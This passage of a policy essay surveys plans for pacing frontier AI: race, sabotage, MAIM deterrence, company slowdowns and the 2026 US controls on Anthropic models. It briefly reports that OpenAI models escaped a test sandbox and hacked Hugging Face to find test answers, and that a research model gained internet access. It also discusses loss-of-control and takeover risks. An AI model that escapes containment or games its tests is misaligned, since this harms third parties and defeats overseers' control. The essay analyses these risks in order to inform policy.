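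Karnofsky considered the careful-company measure the trickiest, and he disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and held shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company has to stay competitive to be useful in this role, so it can always find a reason to move quickly now and be careful later. Karnofsky also accepted that far more capable systems might follow roughly human-level AI within months, but he hoped that the human-level systems could do a great deal of safety work in that time. This part of the playbook is much less like Lindblom's method, because people would have to rely on the AI to find its own faults, with little time to check the results.

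### The race that nobody has to choose

*AI 2040*'s Plan D describes what might happen if companies keep competing and the government's small steps never slow them down. In Hamamoto's summary of the chapter, the president promises "light-touch AI regulation to prioritize AI innovation", and the big laboratories automate their research and race one another through the resulting explosion in capabilities. They call this "responsible scaling". The public gets long documents describing each model, while officials and outside auditors get briefings. Companies devote at least 1% of their resources to safety.

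The dates and research speeds in the table come from the Plan D chapter, as Hamamoto reports them. The last column shows how long 30 days of software research at each speed would take at the 2026 pace.

| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Speed of AI software research (2026 = 1) | Research that fits into 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2030 | Automated coder | 5 | 5 months |
| Mid 2030 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 2 years |
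| Late 2030 | AI that outperforms top experts | 250 | 21 years |
| Late 2030 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 2,000 | 164 years |
| Early 2031 | Superintelligence | 10,000 | About 820 years |

Computing power or ideas may run short long before anyone does 820 years of work, so the largest figures are not literal forecasts of progress. But even the pace in the second row is a problem for incremental policy. A regulator that took a month to review a new model in mid 2030 would finish about two years behind, measured at the 2026 pace of progress. The scenario leaves perhaps half a year between the automated coder and the superhuman researcher, which is probably the last period in which ordinary government procedures could keep up.

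*AI 2040* calls Plan D "atrocious" for three reasons. First, it expects companies to lose control of their AI systems if they go through an intelligence explosion at nearly full speed, although one of its six authors puts the chance at about 40%. Second, it says that if the systems do obey someone, a chief executive or a president will have a tempting opportunity to become a dictator. Third, it says the race could start a world war, because China, Russia, India, Europe and Brazil would eventually realise what was happening and fear American domination.

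These objections depend on different assumptions. Solving alignment would remove most of the danger of losing control, but it would increase the danger of dictatorship, since an obedient superintelligence is much more useful to a dictator than a disobedient one. The risk of war depends on whether other countries notice a takeoff in time to react. If it were very fast and secret, they might have no chance to, which would make war less likely but leave one company or government with even more power. All three outcomes are a problem for trial and error, because it is hard to see who would correct the mistake afterwards.

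Plan D can happen without anyone wanting this outcome. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand the dangers and continue anyway, perhaps because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals or Xi Jinping. Each company then makes a defensible choice, but nobody chooses the overall pace. A government can contribute in the same way if it judges each restriction separately and finds that each would reduce its lead over China. The team's forecasters all consider Plan D the most likely of the courses they compare.

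Barnett and Scher described a similar scenario, Light-Touch, but doubted that it could last, because governments would want more control once AI became important to their armies and economies. If a government took over the companies and kept racing, the result would no longer be Light-Touch but could still be Plan D.

### American policy in 2026

The Trump administration began 2026 committed to light regulation, but by the summer it was deciding who could use particular models. The change began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. In late May the White House was ready to issue an executive order on advanced AI and had invited leading executives, but it abruptly postponed the order (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). President Trump said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China (Axios, *The hidden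 risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for developing or releasing models. It contains nothing about misalignment or the automation of AI research.

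Ten days later the government used a stronger tool, export control law. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from the public. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered this use of the law legally plausible but the facts murky. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that officials had relied on verbal evidence and produced no expert evaluation, even though Anthropic said the government had earlier helped test the model and given assurances that it was safe.

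The government retreated almost as quickly. About two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without an export licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models. In *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Chatham House called the administration's approach volatile. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but gave no criteria for doing so, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*.

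On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted users, as Stratfor reported in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October Conner (2026) was still asking, in the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

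Conner's full title calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. No law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model, but any company that ignores the voluntary process now knows what the Commerce Department can do. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, also describes the system as licensing that is voluntary in name only. The Cato Institute agrees that it has become licensing, even though the two organizations seldom want the same things from a regulator. Their agreement makes the description more convincing, but it doesn't settle whether the government should license models openly or stop licensing them.

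### Whether this was the start of pacing

Pacing means deliberately setting how fast the most capable AI advances, and by that standard the events of June were mostly muddling through. Officials controlled who could use finished models, but they did not limit the size of training runs or the use of AI in research, and they had no target speed. The ban on foreign employees may have temporarily disrupted Anthropic's work, but that looks like a side effect. The restrictions lasted 18 days, whereas Plan C+ in *AI 2040* requires a slowdown of at least two months. In July, Zvi wrote that America had been on Plan D before Mythos and was "mostly" still on it.

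The episode still matters because a government that had just promised not to license AI models forced a leading company to withdraw two of them with a single letter, without a new law. A later administration could use the same power to pace development if it had public criteria and extended its rules to models that companies use only internally. It could also use that power to punish a company it disliked, which Transformer suggested might have happened here.

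The June controls also test Lindblom's method. They could be imposed and lifted quickly, so the government could correct a mistake. But small steps improve policy only if people can compare what officials expected with what happened, and here outsiders could see neither the evidence nor the rule. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, from Tech Policy Press, suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a threshold based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. Congress could then at least see whether officials were applying the threshold consistently.

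Secrecy also weakens the watchdogs Lindblom relied on. Anthropic could negotiate privately with the White House, but its customers had no warning and no say. If the government had overlooked something important, few people outside the talks would have known enough to point it out.

### Whether correction can keep up

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has made the most direct case for muddling through in response to *AI 2040*. Krier complains that Plan A "bakes in too much and leaves little space" for trial and error, but does not object to preparation, according to the first version of the *AI 2040* team's reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier also doubts the scenario's economics, particularly its 50% growth in a single year and its quick move from AI that can do a task to robots that companies can legally and reliably use for almost all work.

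The revised *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* argues that Plan A would allow more trial and error than the alternatives. Plan A would give people ten extra years to experiment before superintelligence, whereas the alternatives would allow a few months at most to try different approaches to alignment. It would also let academics and the public see the results, which companies now keep to themselves. The response describes Krier as in practice advocating something like Plan D.

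This argument has some merit, because trial and error needs time between trials. But the team's answer is a little too convenient, as one reader objected in the comments. Plan A starts with very large commitments, including a pause on training and the publication of nearly all AI research, and governments would find the publication hard to reverse. In most areas of technology, nobody would call holding back progress the experimental option. The dispute is about which irreversible step is worse, and that depends heavily on how close superintelligence is.

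Another argument for carrying on is that safety researchers learn from the systems they are trying to make safe. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Zvi quotes, asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Mythos safe. Tabarrok thinks alignment has improved along with capabilities because customers want products they can control. *AI 2040* partly agrees. It accepts that stopping at the level of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would have slowed safety research, and its plan has AI reach roughly the level of top human experts before a long pause.

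The market argument is less convincing for the most serious failures. Customers can reward a model for following instructions, and they will notice if it deletes their files, but they have no good way to tell whether a well-behaved model is aligned or only behaving well until it has a chance to do otherwise. Companies also make many important decisions about internal research models, which have no outside customers.

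An incident in July 2026 gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of Daniel Kokotajlo's views, the models were trying to find the answers to a test. Kokotajlo expects the failures of future systems with longer-term goals to be far more ambitious, and thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. An incrementalist could reply that people discovered the break-in, the damage was limited, and companies can now improve their containment, which is how the method is supposed to work. Both readings are reasonable. The incident met Lindblom's conditions because the models were pursuing a short-term goal and did not hide well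 enough, and neither fact is much reassurance about a more capable model.

Slow progress would help, but it might not be enough. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* addresses people who expect roughly business as usual, only faster, with society coping somehow. It argues that even if takeoff is smooth, there is no safe way to muddle through without perfect safeguards. Zvi describes one way muddling through could fail without any sudden disaster. Companies and governments hand more decisions to AI because those that don't will lose to those that do, and after enough of these steps humans no longer have the power to reverse them. Each step might look small and sensible to the people taking it. "Perfect safeguards" is a very demanding standard, and the argument assumes that institutions won't adapt during those decades, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will.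 Still, the essay identifies a case that Lindblom's method handles poorly, where the whole sequence of steps can't be reversed even though each step could have been when it was taken.

In the comments on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a member of the Plan A team conceded to a critic that even under a treaty, beyond research transparency and the threat of mutual compute destruction, countries would still "muddle through" and handle problems case by case. Someone could therefore support both incremental regulation and Plan A, as long as the treaty kept progress slow enough for the regulation to work.

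Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure whether AI will be a normal technology or lead to superintelligence by about 2030. In a comment that Zvi reproduces, Buterin suggests that people on both sides of this question agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an engineered super-pandemic. Both sides could accept this bargain, because people who think AI is a normal technology don't expect those events and people who fear superintelligence do. In the meantime, Buterin would invest in defences that are useful either way, such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics.

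Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone could make the promise binding, since AI developers have already passed several supposed red lines with little reaction. Choosing triggers is also difficult. Unemployment is easy to measure but could lag far behind research inside the companies, so in a takeoff as fast as Plan D's, it might not reach the threshold until after the last good opportunity to slow down. A better trigger would be the automation of AI research, which a government could detect only if companies had to report how they use their most capable models internally.

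## National lead, sabotage and deterrence

Some plans treat a rival's progress as the main danger. A government that takes this view can try to reach superintelligence first, damage the rival's programme and spend the time gained on safety, or settle into a standoff in which each side threatens to wreck the other's project if it gets too far ahead. An American politician could describe any of these as standing up to China, but they would affect American companies very differently. In a race, the companies go as fast as they can. Under a sabotage plan, they slow down once their lead is long enough, and in a standoff, they have to stay below the level of capability that would provoke an attack.

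### Winning as a nation

The best-known case for a national race is "Situational Awareness", a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expected automated AI research to compress perhaps ten years of algorithmic progress into one year or less. He argued that the country that did this first would gain an overwhelming military advantage, much as American forces in the 1991 Gulf War easily beat an Iraqi army whose equipment was a generation older. He predicted that the US government would realise this and take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading companies would join more or less voluntarily, on terms like defence contractors'.

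Safety in this plan depends on the length of the lead. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a year or two would leave time to stop and fix alignment problems, while a lead of a month or two would force the United States to continue no matter what its researchers found. He also wanted to offer China a share of the benefits in return for staying out of the race, but only once it was clear that the United States would win. His plan therefore includes both a slowdown and a negotiation, but only at a late stage.

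The US National Project scenario begins the same way and ends with the American government in sole control of AI development worldwide. The Strategic Advantage strategy is a little broader, since a group of allies could carry it out. They would nationalise their AI companies, or come close to it, and use the resulting AI to stop hostile or misaligned systems from gaining a foothold. Analysts of this strategy thought it made most sense if transformative AI was less than five years away and alignment was fairly easy. They expected that with more time, an early national project would mostly speed everyone up, and that if alignment was very hard, it wouldn't matter who won. They also thought the strategy would be hard to abandon, because other countries would have little reason to trust a state that had just tried to dominate them.

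The United States has talked about such a project more than it has tried one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or surpasses humans. A year later President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission. Beaumont (2025), in *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*, reported that it would bring companies together with universities and national laboratories. The White House compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the first stage was to identify the computers, datasets and models it could use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration touts Genesis Mission to try and win the AI race*. A commentary on China-US Focus rejected the comparison because the Manhattan Project was a top-secret wartime effort to build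 a weapon. The commentary seems right, since the Genesis Mission is about using AI for science and leaves the leading companies free to compete with one another.

### Sabotage to buy time

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to slow down voluntarily. In its Plan B, the US government lengthens the country's lead by attacking China's programme, then makes American developers use that lead to work on safety.

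Hamamoto describes a scenario that opens with the president announcing the American-led coalition, while the government merges the staff, chips and algorithms of the major American laboratories into one project. The merger would stop American companies from using up the national lead by racing each other, and would allow a single order to slow them all. But it would also give one politician control of the country's most powerful technology, and the coalition's members would have to trust that politician's assurances about safety.

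How much time sabotage gains depends on how much it slows the rival and for how long. If the United States were three months ahead and stopped completely, China would normally catch up in three months. If sabotage held China to a quarter of its usual speed, catching up would take a year, the shortest lead that counts as Plan B in Greenblatt's scheme. A two-year pause would require holding China to an eighth of its usual speed. Sabotage would not have to slow China as much if the United States built a longer lead before slowing down, or slowed without stopping. Either way, the sabotage would have to keep working for as long as the slowdown lasted, while China tried hard to repair the damage and retaliate.

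In the cyber-only variant of Plan B, the risk of war is lower because the attacker can deny its operations more easily and the damage is often reversible, but this also means the target may recover quickly. In the physical variant, destroyed chips take much longer to replace than disrupted computer systems take to repair, which may be why Lifland's median takeoff is about a year longer. But the risk of war is higher, because China has nuclear weapons and would be very unlikely to overlook an attack on its buildings.

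In the scenario, the conflict moves from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and each country escalates because it fears the other will reach superintelligence first. By 2031 China is on course to reach it anyway, and the US president's advisers offer a choice between war and a handoff to American AI systems, hoping these are trustworthy enough and can keep the country ahead. The AI Futures Project would advise the president to refuse both options and look for a better plan.

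That dilemma arises because sabotage under Plan B delays the moment when China catches up but doesn't settle what happens then. If safety researchers solve alignment in that time, the handoff is much less dangerous and the plan may succeed. If they need longer, the government has to escalate again.

Hamamoto says the team has "complicated feelings" about Plan B. Done well, it might allow a longer slowdown than a single company could manage alone, but even then the team considers it much worse than a verified agreement or a halt. The team also worries that officials could easily approve the sabotage and then decline to slow down, especially if the attacks had convinced them that China was more dangerous than they had thought. That would add an early conflict and a more powerful president to the risks of an ordinary race.

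*AI 2040* says in a footnote that armed forces would prepare offensive options under any of its plans, including the cooperative one. A military's list of possible targets therefore doesn't show that its government has chosen Plan B.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats the advertisement as part of a long campaign by technology companies that stood to gain from the idea of a race. Within weeks Wang had co-written "Superintelligence Strategy" with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The paper warns against trying to win outright, arguing that a bid for AI dominance would provoke rivals into sabotaging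 it.

The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that seems close to a decisive advantage can expect others to disable its project before it finishes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to damage. They want governments to acknowledge it and make it more stable. The paper's other two parts, on keeping AI from terrorists and on staying economically competitive, don't depend on the threat of sabotage.

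The threat works through an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly serious responses that a state announces in advance so its rival knows what to expect.

| Step | What the threatening state does | What it needs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watches the rival's AI projects | Good information about how advanced they are | It misses a hidden project |
| Covert sabotage | Interferes without admitting it | Access that the rival hasn't closed off | The rival repairs the damage and misses the warning |
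| Open cyberattack | Disrupts AI projects or the supply of chips | Weaknesses in the rival's systems | The rival retaliates in kind |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or their power plants with conventional weapons | The location of the compute that matters | War between nuclear powers |
| Wider threats | Threatens things unrelated to AI | Something the rival values more than its AI lead | The conflict has no obvious limit |

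For the threat of sabotage to deter anyone, each state must be able to see roughly how far the other's AI project has progressed and damage it before it succeeds. Each must also believe that the other would carry out an attack, and that it won't be attacked if it holds back. Satellites can find a very large data centre, but their images don't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or automating AI research. The paper therefore suggests more transparency between rivals. It also suggests that governments build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

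In its most developed form, MAIM requires states to keep their own AI projects vulnerable. They might even install off-switches that several governments control jointly. No company would normally run its most valuable asset this way, but the reasoning behind MAIM is that if a state could protect its project completely, its rivals would have to attack before the protection was finished.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises deliberate vulnerability in a different plan, but the criticism applies here too. A nuclear submarine helps keep the peace because it can survive a first strike, so its owner can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. The owner of a vulnerable data centre may think it has to use its chips before it loses them. That could lead it to rush a training run, or to attack its rival's data centres during a false alarm.

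*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the difference from nuclear deterrence into a formula. A nuclear first strike is worth trying only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can respond. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is one half, the prize must be worth more than 102. If π falls to one tenth, the prize must be worth more than 910. Submarines keep π very low, so attacking is almost never worthwhile and waiting is safe. In a race to human-level AI and beyond, waiting isn't safe. A country that loses to an obedient AI has no way to hit back afterwards, and if the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers as well.

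MAIM is meant to fill this gap by threatening to attack a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to retaliate after a strike. This makes the timing much harder to get right. A president who receives evidence of a nuclear strike has a clear reason to retaliate, but one who hears that Chinese research has sped up by perhaps 40% has to decide whether to attack a country that hasn't attacked anyone.

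Most critics of MAIM have focused on this problem. In an April 2025 article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis listed changes the proposal would need to meet the normal conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that states could see enough of each other's projects, or be confident that sabotage would delay them for long. Defenders can answer that deterrence doesn't require certainty, since a government that sees a one in three chance of losing its best data centre has good reason to be careful. Critics also still have to say what would work better between two countries that don't trust each other.

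Better security could also undermine the threat of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as an alternative to racing, but warns that AI may improve surveillance and cyber defence so much that covert sabotage and hacking stop working. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. A state could no longer send a small warning and would have to either do nothing or start a war. This creates a trade-off, because the security that keeps criminals and terrorists from stealing a model also removes states' options short of a missile strike. Jointly controlled off-switches would help, since they would let a state stop a project without breaking into it.

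### Giving more countries the power to stop a project

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would combine MAIM with an international organisation. Member states would put most of the world's advanced chips into a few secure facilities, where the organisation would coordinate AI development. It would initially make decisions somewhat like the European Coal and Steel Community, the 1950s body that put French and German heavy industry under common rules. Both the organisation and each member state could monitor the work and stop it. The organisation would stop it by cutting off access to chips and models, while states would have graduated responses, from collective off-switches to intervention by one country in an extreme case.

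The two sources of control are supposed to check each other. The states could shut the organisation down if it tried to seize power, and the organisation could refuse compute to a state that cheated.

The proposal addresses a weakness in ordinary MAIM. States that watch only the largest data centres may miss progress elsewhere, because developers can increasingly split training between sites and get better results from the same hardware. By the proposal's estimate, better algorithms make a fixed stock of chips about ten times more capable each year. At that rate, a hidden cluster with 1% of a leading project's computing power would match the project's present capability in two years, provided it could keep up with the new methods. Concentrating most chips in a few places would make the remaining ones easier to watch.

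The proposal also addresses the risk that two countries with equally capable AI would still compete over how quickly they let it run their factories, armies and government departments. Each might give up more human control than it wanted, for fear that the other would do so first. Monitoring therefore has to cover what AI systems do as well as how developers train them.

It would be difficult to get the United States and China to hand over their chips, so the proposal is for France, Britain, the European Union and other willing countries to begin without them. These countries would form an open coalition, announce which kinds of AI project they would consider intolerable, and argue that the alternative is nuclear instability. They would keep their stated limits somewhat ambiguous to discourage rivals from going right up to them.

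This plan gives middle powers a larger role than most plans do, but their leverage is limited. A country that depends on American weapons and software could easily announce a limit but would find it extremely hard to enforce against Washington. Allowing many states to intervene also makes a mistaken intervention more likely. If ten countries each had an independent 2% chance per year of stopping a project because of a false alarm, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be about 18%. Mistakenly using an off-switch might delay a project by a few days, but a mistaken missile strike would be far worse, so the plan depends heavily on states using the mild options first.

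### Four premises of a national lead

Aschenbrenner's argument and most arguments like it depend on four assumptions: the first country to reach superintelligence gains decisive power, it can keep its lead, it can control its AI, and its rivals won't attack before it gets there.

The argument that AI could provide decisive power is that it could compress many years of military research into a short time. An OpenAI paper on international security describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, producing a century of progress at the old rate by 2040. If that progress made submarines easy to find, it would weaken the forces that nuclear powers rely on to survive a first strike.

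The same example supports the main objection. The new sensors still take ten years to arrive, because a country has to build them, test them and install them across an ocean, while its rival works on ways to hide. To overpower a nuclear state, the leader would have to neutralise nearly all of its weapons, since a few that survived could destroy several cities. A rival only months behind would also have very capable AI of its own. Believers in decisive power reply that superintelligence would speed up manufacturing as well as research, and that nobody should rely on the process being slow. That reply is reasonable, but it gives more reason to fear a rival's superintelligence than to expect a clean victory from one's own.

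Keeping the lead is harder than getting it. Mahmood (2026), who testified to a House committee for the America First Policy Institute, described China as a fast follower that increasingly relies on theft because it is weak in capital, talent and chips. On this view, America could widen its lead by protecting its secrets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is less optimistic about how soon that could happen. It states that foreign intelligence services have probably already penetrated American laboratories, and warns that Chinese components in a national project's data centres could contain hidden means of surveillance or sabotage. Replacing those supply chains would take years, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

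Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that slowing the United States would also slow China, because so much Chinese progress builds on American progress. If he is right, a fast American project also speeds up China's. This weakens the claim that China gains a month for every month of American restraint, though it doesn't mean China would stop if the United States did.

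*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what the winner does next. If the United States reaches human-level AI a year or two before China and then waits, China gets there too, and the race has gained America very little. Even if automated research turned that lead into a much larger gap in ability, as a defender of the race can argue, the gap wouldn't stop China from continuing. To stop China, the United States would have to sabotage its programme, use force, or persuade it to accept a deal. A plan to win is therefore incomplete until it specifies which of these comes afterwards. Aschenbrenner does propose a deal.

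Comparisons with the Manhattan Project work least well for the third premise, that the winner can control its AI. Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons are much less dangerous to their owner than AI would be. A warhead is very unlikely to explode by accident, but he is far less confident that AI systems would stay under control. A president also could not use nuclear missiles to become a dictator at home, while a superintelligence would be useful for almost any political purpose.

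Supporters of a national lead can reasonably reply that it would give the government time for safety work. A government project with no domestic competitor and a two-year lead could stop when researchers found something alarming, while a company with a rival two weeks behind could not. But the government would also need that time to stay ahead. Using it all to extend the lead would leave the safety work undone, and the country's rival would catch up if the project worked on alignment instead. The government could divide the time, but it would do so under pressure from officials who had supported the project in order to win.

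Historically, states have usually held back from a first strike. The United States in the early 1960s and the Soviet Union in 1969 both considered attacking China's nuclear programme, and neither did. Attacking American data centres would be even riskier, because the United States already has a nuclear arsenal. However, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a state that expected to lose its independence permanently might take risks that it would never take over an ordinary weapons programme. A cyberattack would also be much less risky than a bombing raid. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. China might not need to attack the American mainland, because so many of America's chips come from Taiwan.

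### The Manhattan Trap

The four premises also conflict with one another. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing is self-defeating under the assumptions a supporter would make: that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive.

If superintelligence would let America disarm China, China has a strong reason to act before America gets it, so the first premise undermines the fourth. An AI that could defeat a great power would also be very dangerous if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, a small group would hold power that courts, elections and armies could no longer check, even though the race was meant to protect democracy. All these dangers would be smaller if superintelligence were less powerful, but then most of the reason to race would disappear too.

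Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint to winning a race, because winning is so dangerous, and races only if it expects the other to. People often assume instead that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Suppose a government rates joint restraint at 4, racing while its rival holds back at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while its rival races at 1. It should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If it instead rates racing alone at 4 and joint restraint at 3, it should race whatever it believes about the rival. In the first case, better inspections could change its decision by making the rival's restraint easier to confirm. In the second, inspections help only if they come with penalties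 for cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium.

The weak point is that the scores depend on what leaders believe. A president who thinks that engineers will probably keep control of superintelligence may still rate winning above a deal, and for that president the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. One such leader in either capital would make cooperation much harder. Katzke and Futerman have a good argument against anyone who accepts both that superintelligence would be overwhelming and that controlling it is doubtful. Their argument is weaker against someone who is worried about China but not very worried about alignment, as many supporters of a national race seem to be.

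A supporter could also accept that the trap exists and reply that it applies to both sides. If China will race whatever the United States does, American restraint doesn't prevent a war or a loss of control and only changes who is responsible. The strength of that reply depends on whether China is racing for superintelligence or following closely behind and building useful products. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* points out that the United States can win easily if China isn't racing.

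### Where sabotage and deterrence shade into other plans

Suppose American agencies disrupt several Chinese AI projects, and American companies use the next year to train larger models as quickly as they can. This would still be a race, even though the attacks resemble Plan B, because the American companies haven't slowed down. If Chinese retaliation slowed them slightly, that wouldn't count as Plan B either, because the government wouldn't have chosen the slowdown. Evidence of Plan B would have to come from inside the American project, such as an order to delay the next model until safety researchers had finished their tests.

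In its first year, a government faithfully following Plan B might sabotage China and race at home, because it needs a longer lead before slowing down. A government that never intended to slow down would look the same at that stage. The president could make the two easier to tell apart by saying in advance how long a lead was enough, but no president would want to reveal to China when the United States planned to slow down.

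Deterrence that works for years looks more like coordinated pacing. *Against racing to AGI* points out that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a racing state wants to slow only its rival. If the United States and China both kept their AI below a certain level for five years because each feared an attack, AI would develop at much the same pace as under a treaty with that limit. *AI 2040*'s cooperative plan is backed by a threat to destroy compute, which Zvi describes as a version of MAIM, so the two approaches already share some mechanisms.

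A treaty still differs from simple deterrence because both governments know the limit and can raise it together when safety research improves. Under deterrence, each has to guess what the other will tolerate, and a cautious guess by one may look like weakness to the other. A treaty can also require companies to do safety work during the delay, while a threat of sabotage can only punish them for going too far.

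A standoff could gradually turn into pacing. The two governments might begin by telling each other which projects they would attack. They might then allow a few inspections, since an attack based on bad information would hurt both of them, and later agree on off-switches that would make missile strikes unnecessary. At some point they would be setting a pace together, whether or not they had signed anything. Cooperation could also break down if one side improved its security until it no longer feared sabotage and decided to push ahead.

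## Slowing down alone, by company decision or national law

A company or a country can slow its own AI development without waiting for anyone else to agree. *AI 2040* calls this Plan C when the leading company chooses it and Plan C+ when a national government requires it. Rivals keep developing AI in both cases, so the slowdown can last only until they catch up.

### How a company burns its lead

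A company following Plan C would spend some of the delay on safety research with models it already has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that such research is far more useful now than in 2023, when campaigners called for a pause. He says that studying alignment on the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because those models couldn't deceive or hack much. Current models can do both, so researchers can watch what goes wrong and try to fix it.

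The rest of the time goes to precautions that make development slower. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. A company can choose designs whose reasoning humans can read, even if an unreadable design would be more efficient. It can have AI systems monitor its internal agents, and it can limit the information those agents pass to one another. It can also give a named person the authority to withdraw a model that behaves suspiciously. A company that did all of this might slow down considerably without announcing a pause.

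How far the leader can slow down depends on its lead over its closest rival. If takeoff would last 12 months at full speed and the rival is three months behind, the rival will finish in month 15. The leader can therefore take 15 months, averaging 80% of full speed, and finish at the same time as the rival. In general, if a full-speed takeoff lasts T months and the lead is L months, the leader must average at least T / (T + L) of full speed to avoid falling behind.

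| Full-speed takeoff | Lead | Longest takeoff without falling behind | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 weeks | 12.5 months | 96% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 15 months | 80% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 21 months | 57% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 67% |
| 36 months | 3 months | 39 months | 92% |

The company could save the delay for the end. It could run at full speed for nine months and then make the last three months' worth of progress at half speed, which would take six months. This is probably a better use of the lead than spreading the delay evenly, because later models are more dangerous and more helpful with safety research. But the company would have to slow down just when its rivals were catching up, and if it used the whole lead, it would have no time left to deal with a surprise.

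Theft and copying reduce how much the leader can slow down. If the rival steals a model that puts it only one month behind, the leader can stretch takeoff to 13 months instead of 15, which means moving at 92% of full speed. Rivals can also copy a model through distillation, or training their own model on its answers. A company can prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but then it earns nothing from the model.

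American AI developers mostly seem to accept this logic. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that progress might soon need to slow, and a belief that no single company could risk doing so alone. Lifland's medians for the *AI 2040* plans also fit this logic. They put takeoff at 1.1 years under Plan C and one year in an open race, so progress under Plan C averages about 91% of full speed.

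### Pauses and waiting periods in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in two months. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI wrote in November that it now runs frontier training with no live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

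The two pauses add up to about 25 days, slightly less than the month that Plan C requires, and the August one covered only part of the company's training. The September pause was also a response to a particular failure more than a leader's decision to give up some of its lead, and OpenAI wasn't clearly the leader.

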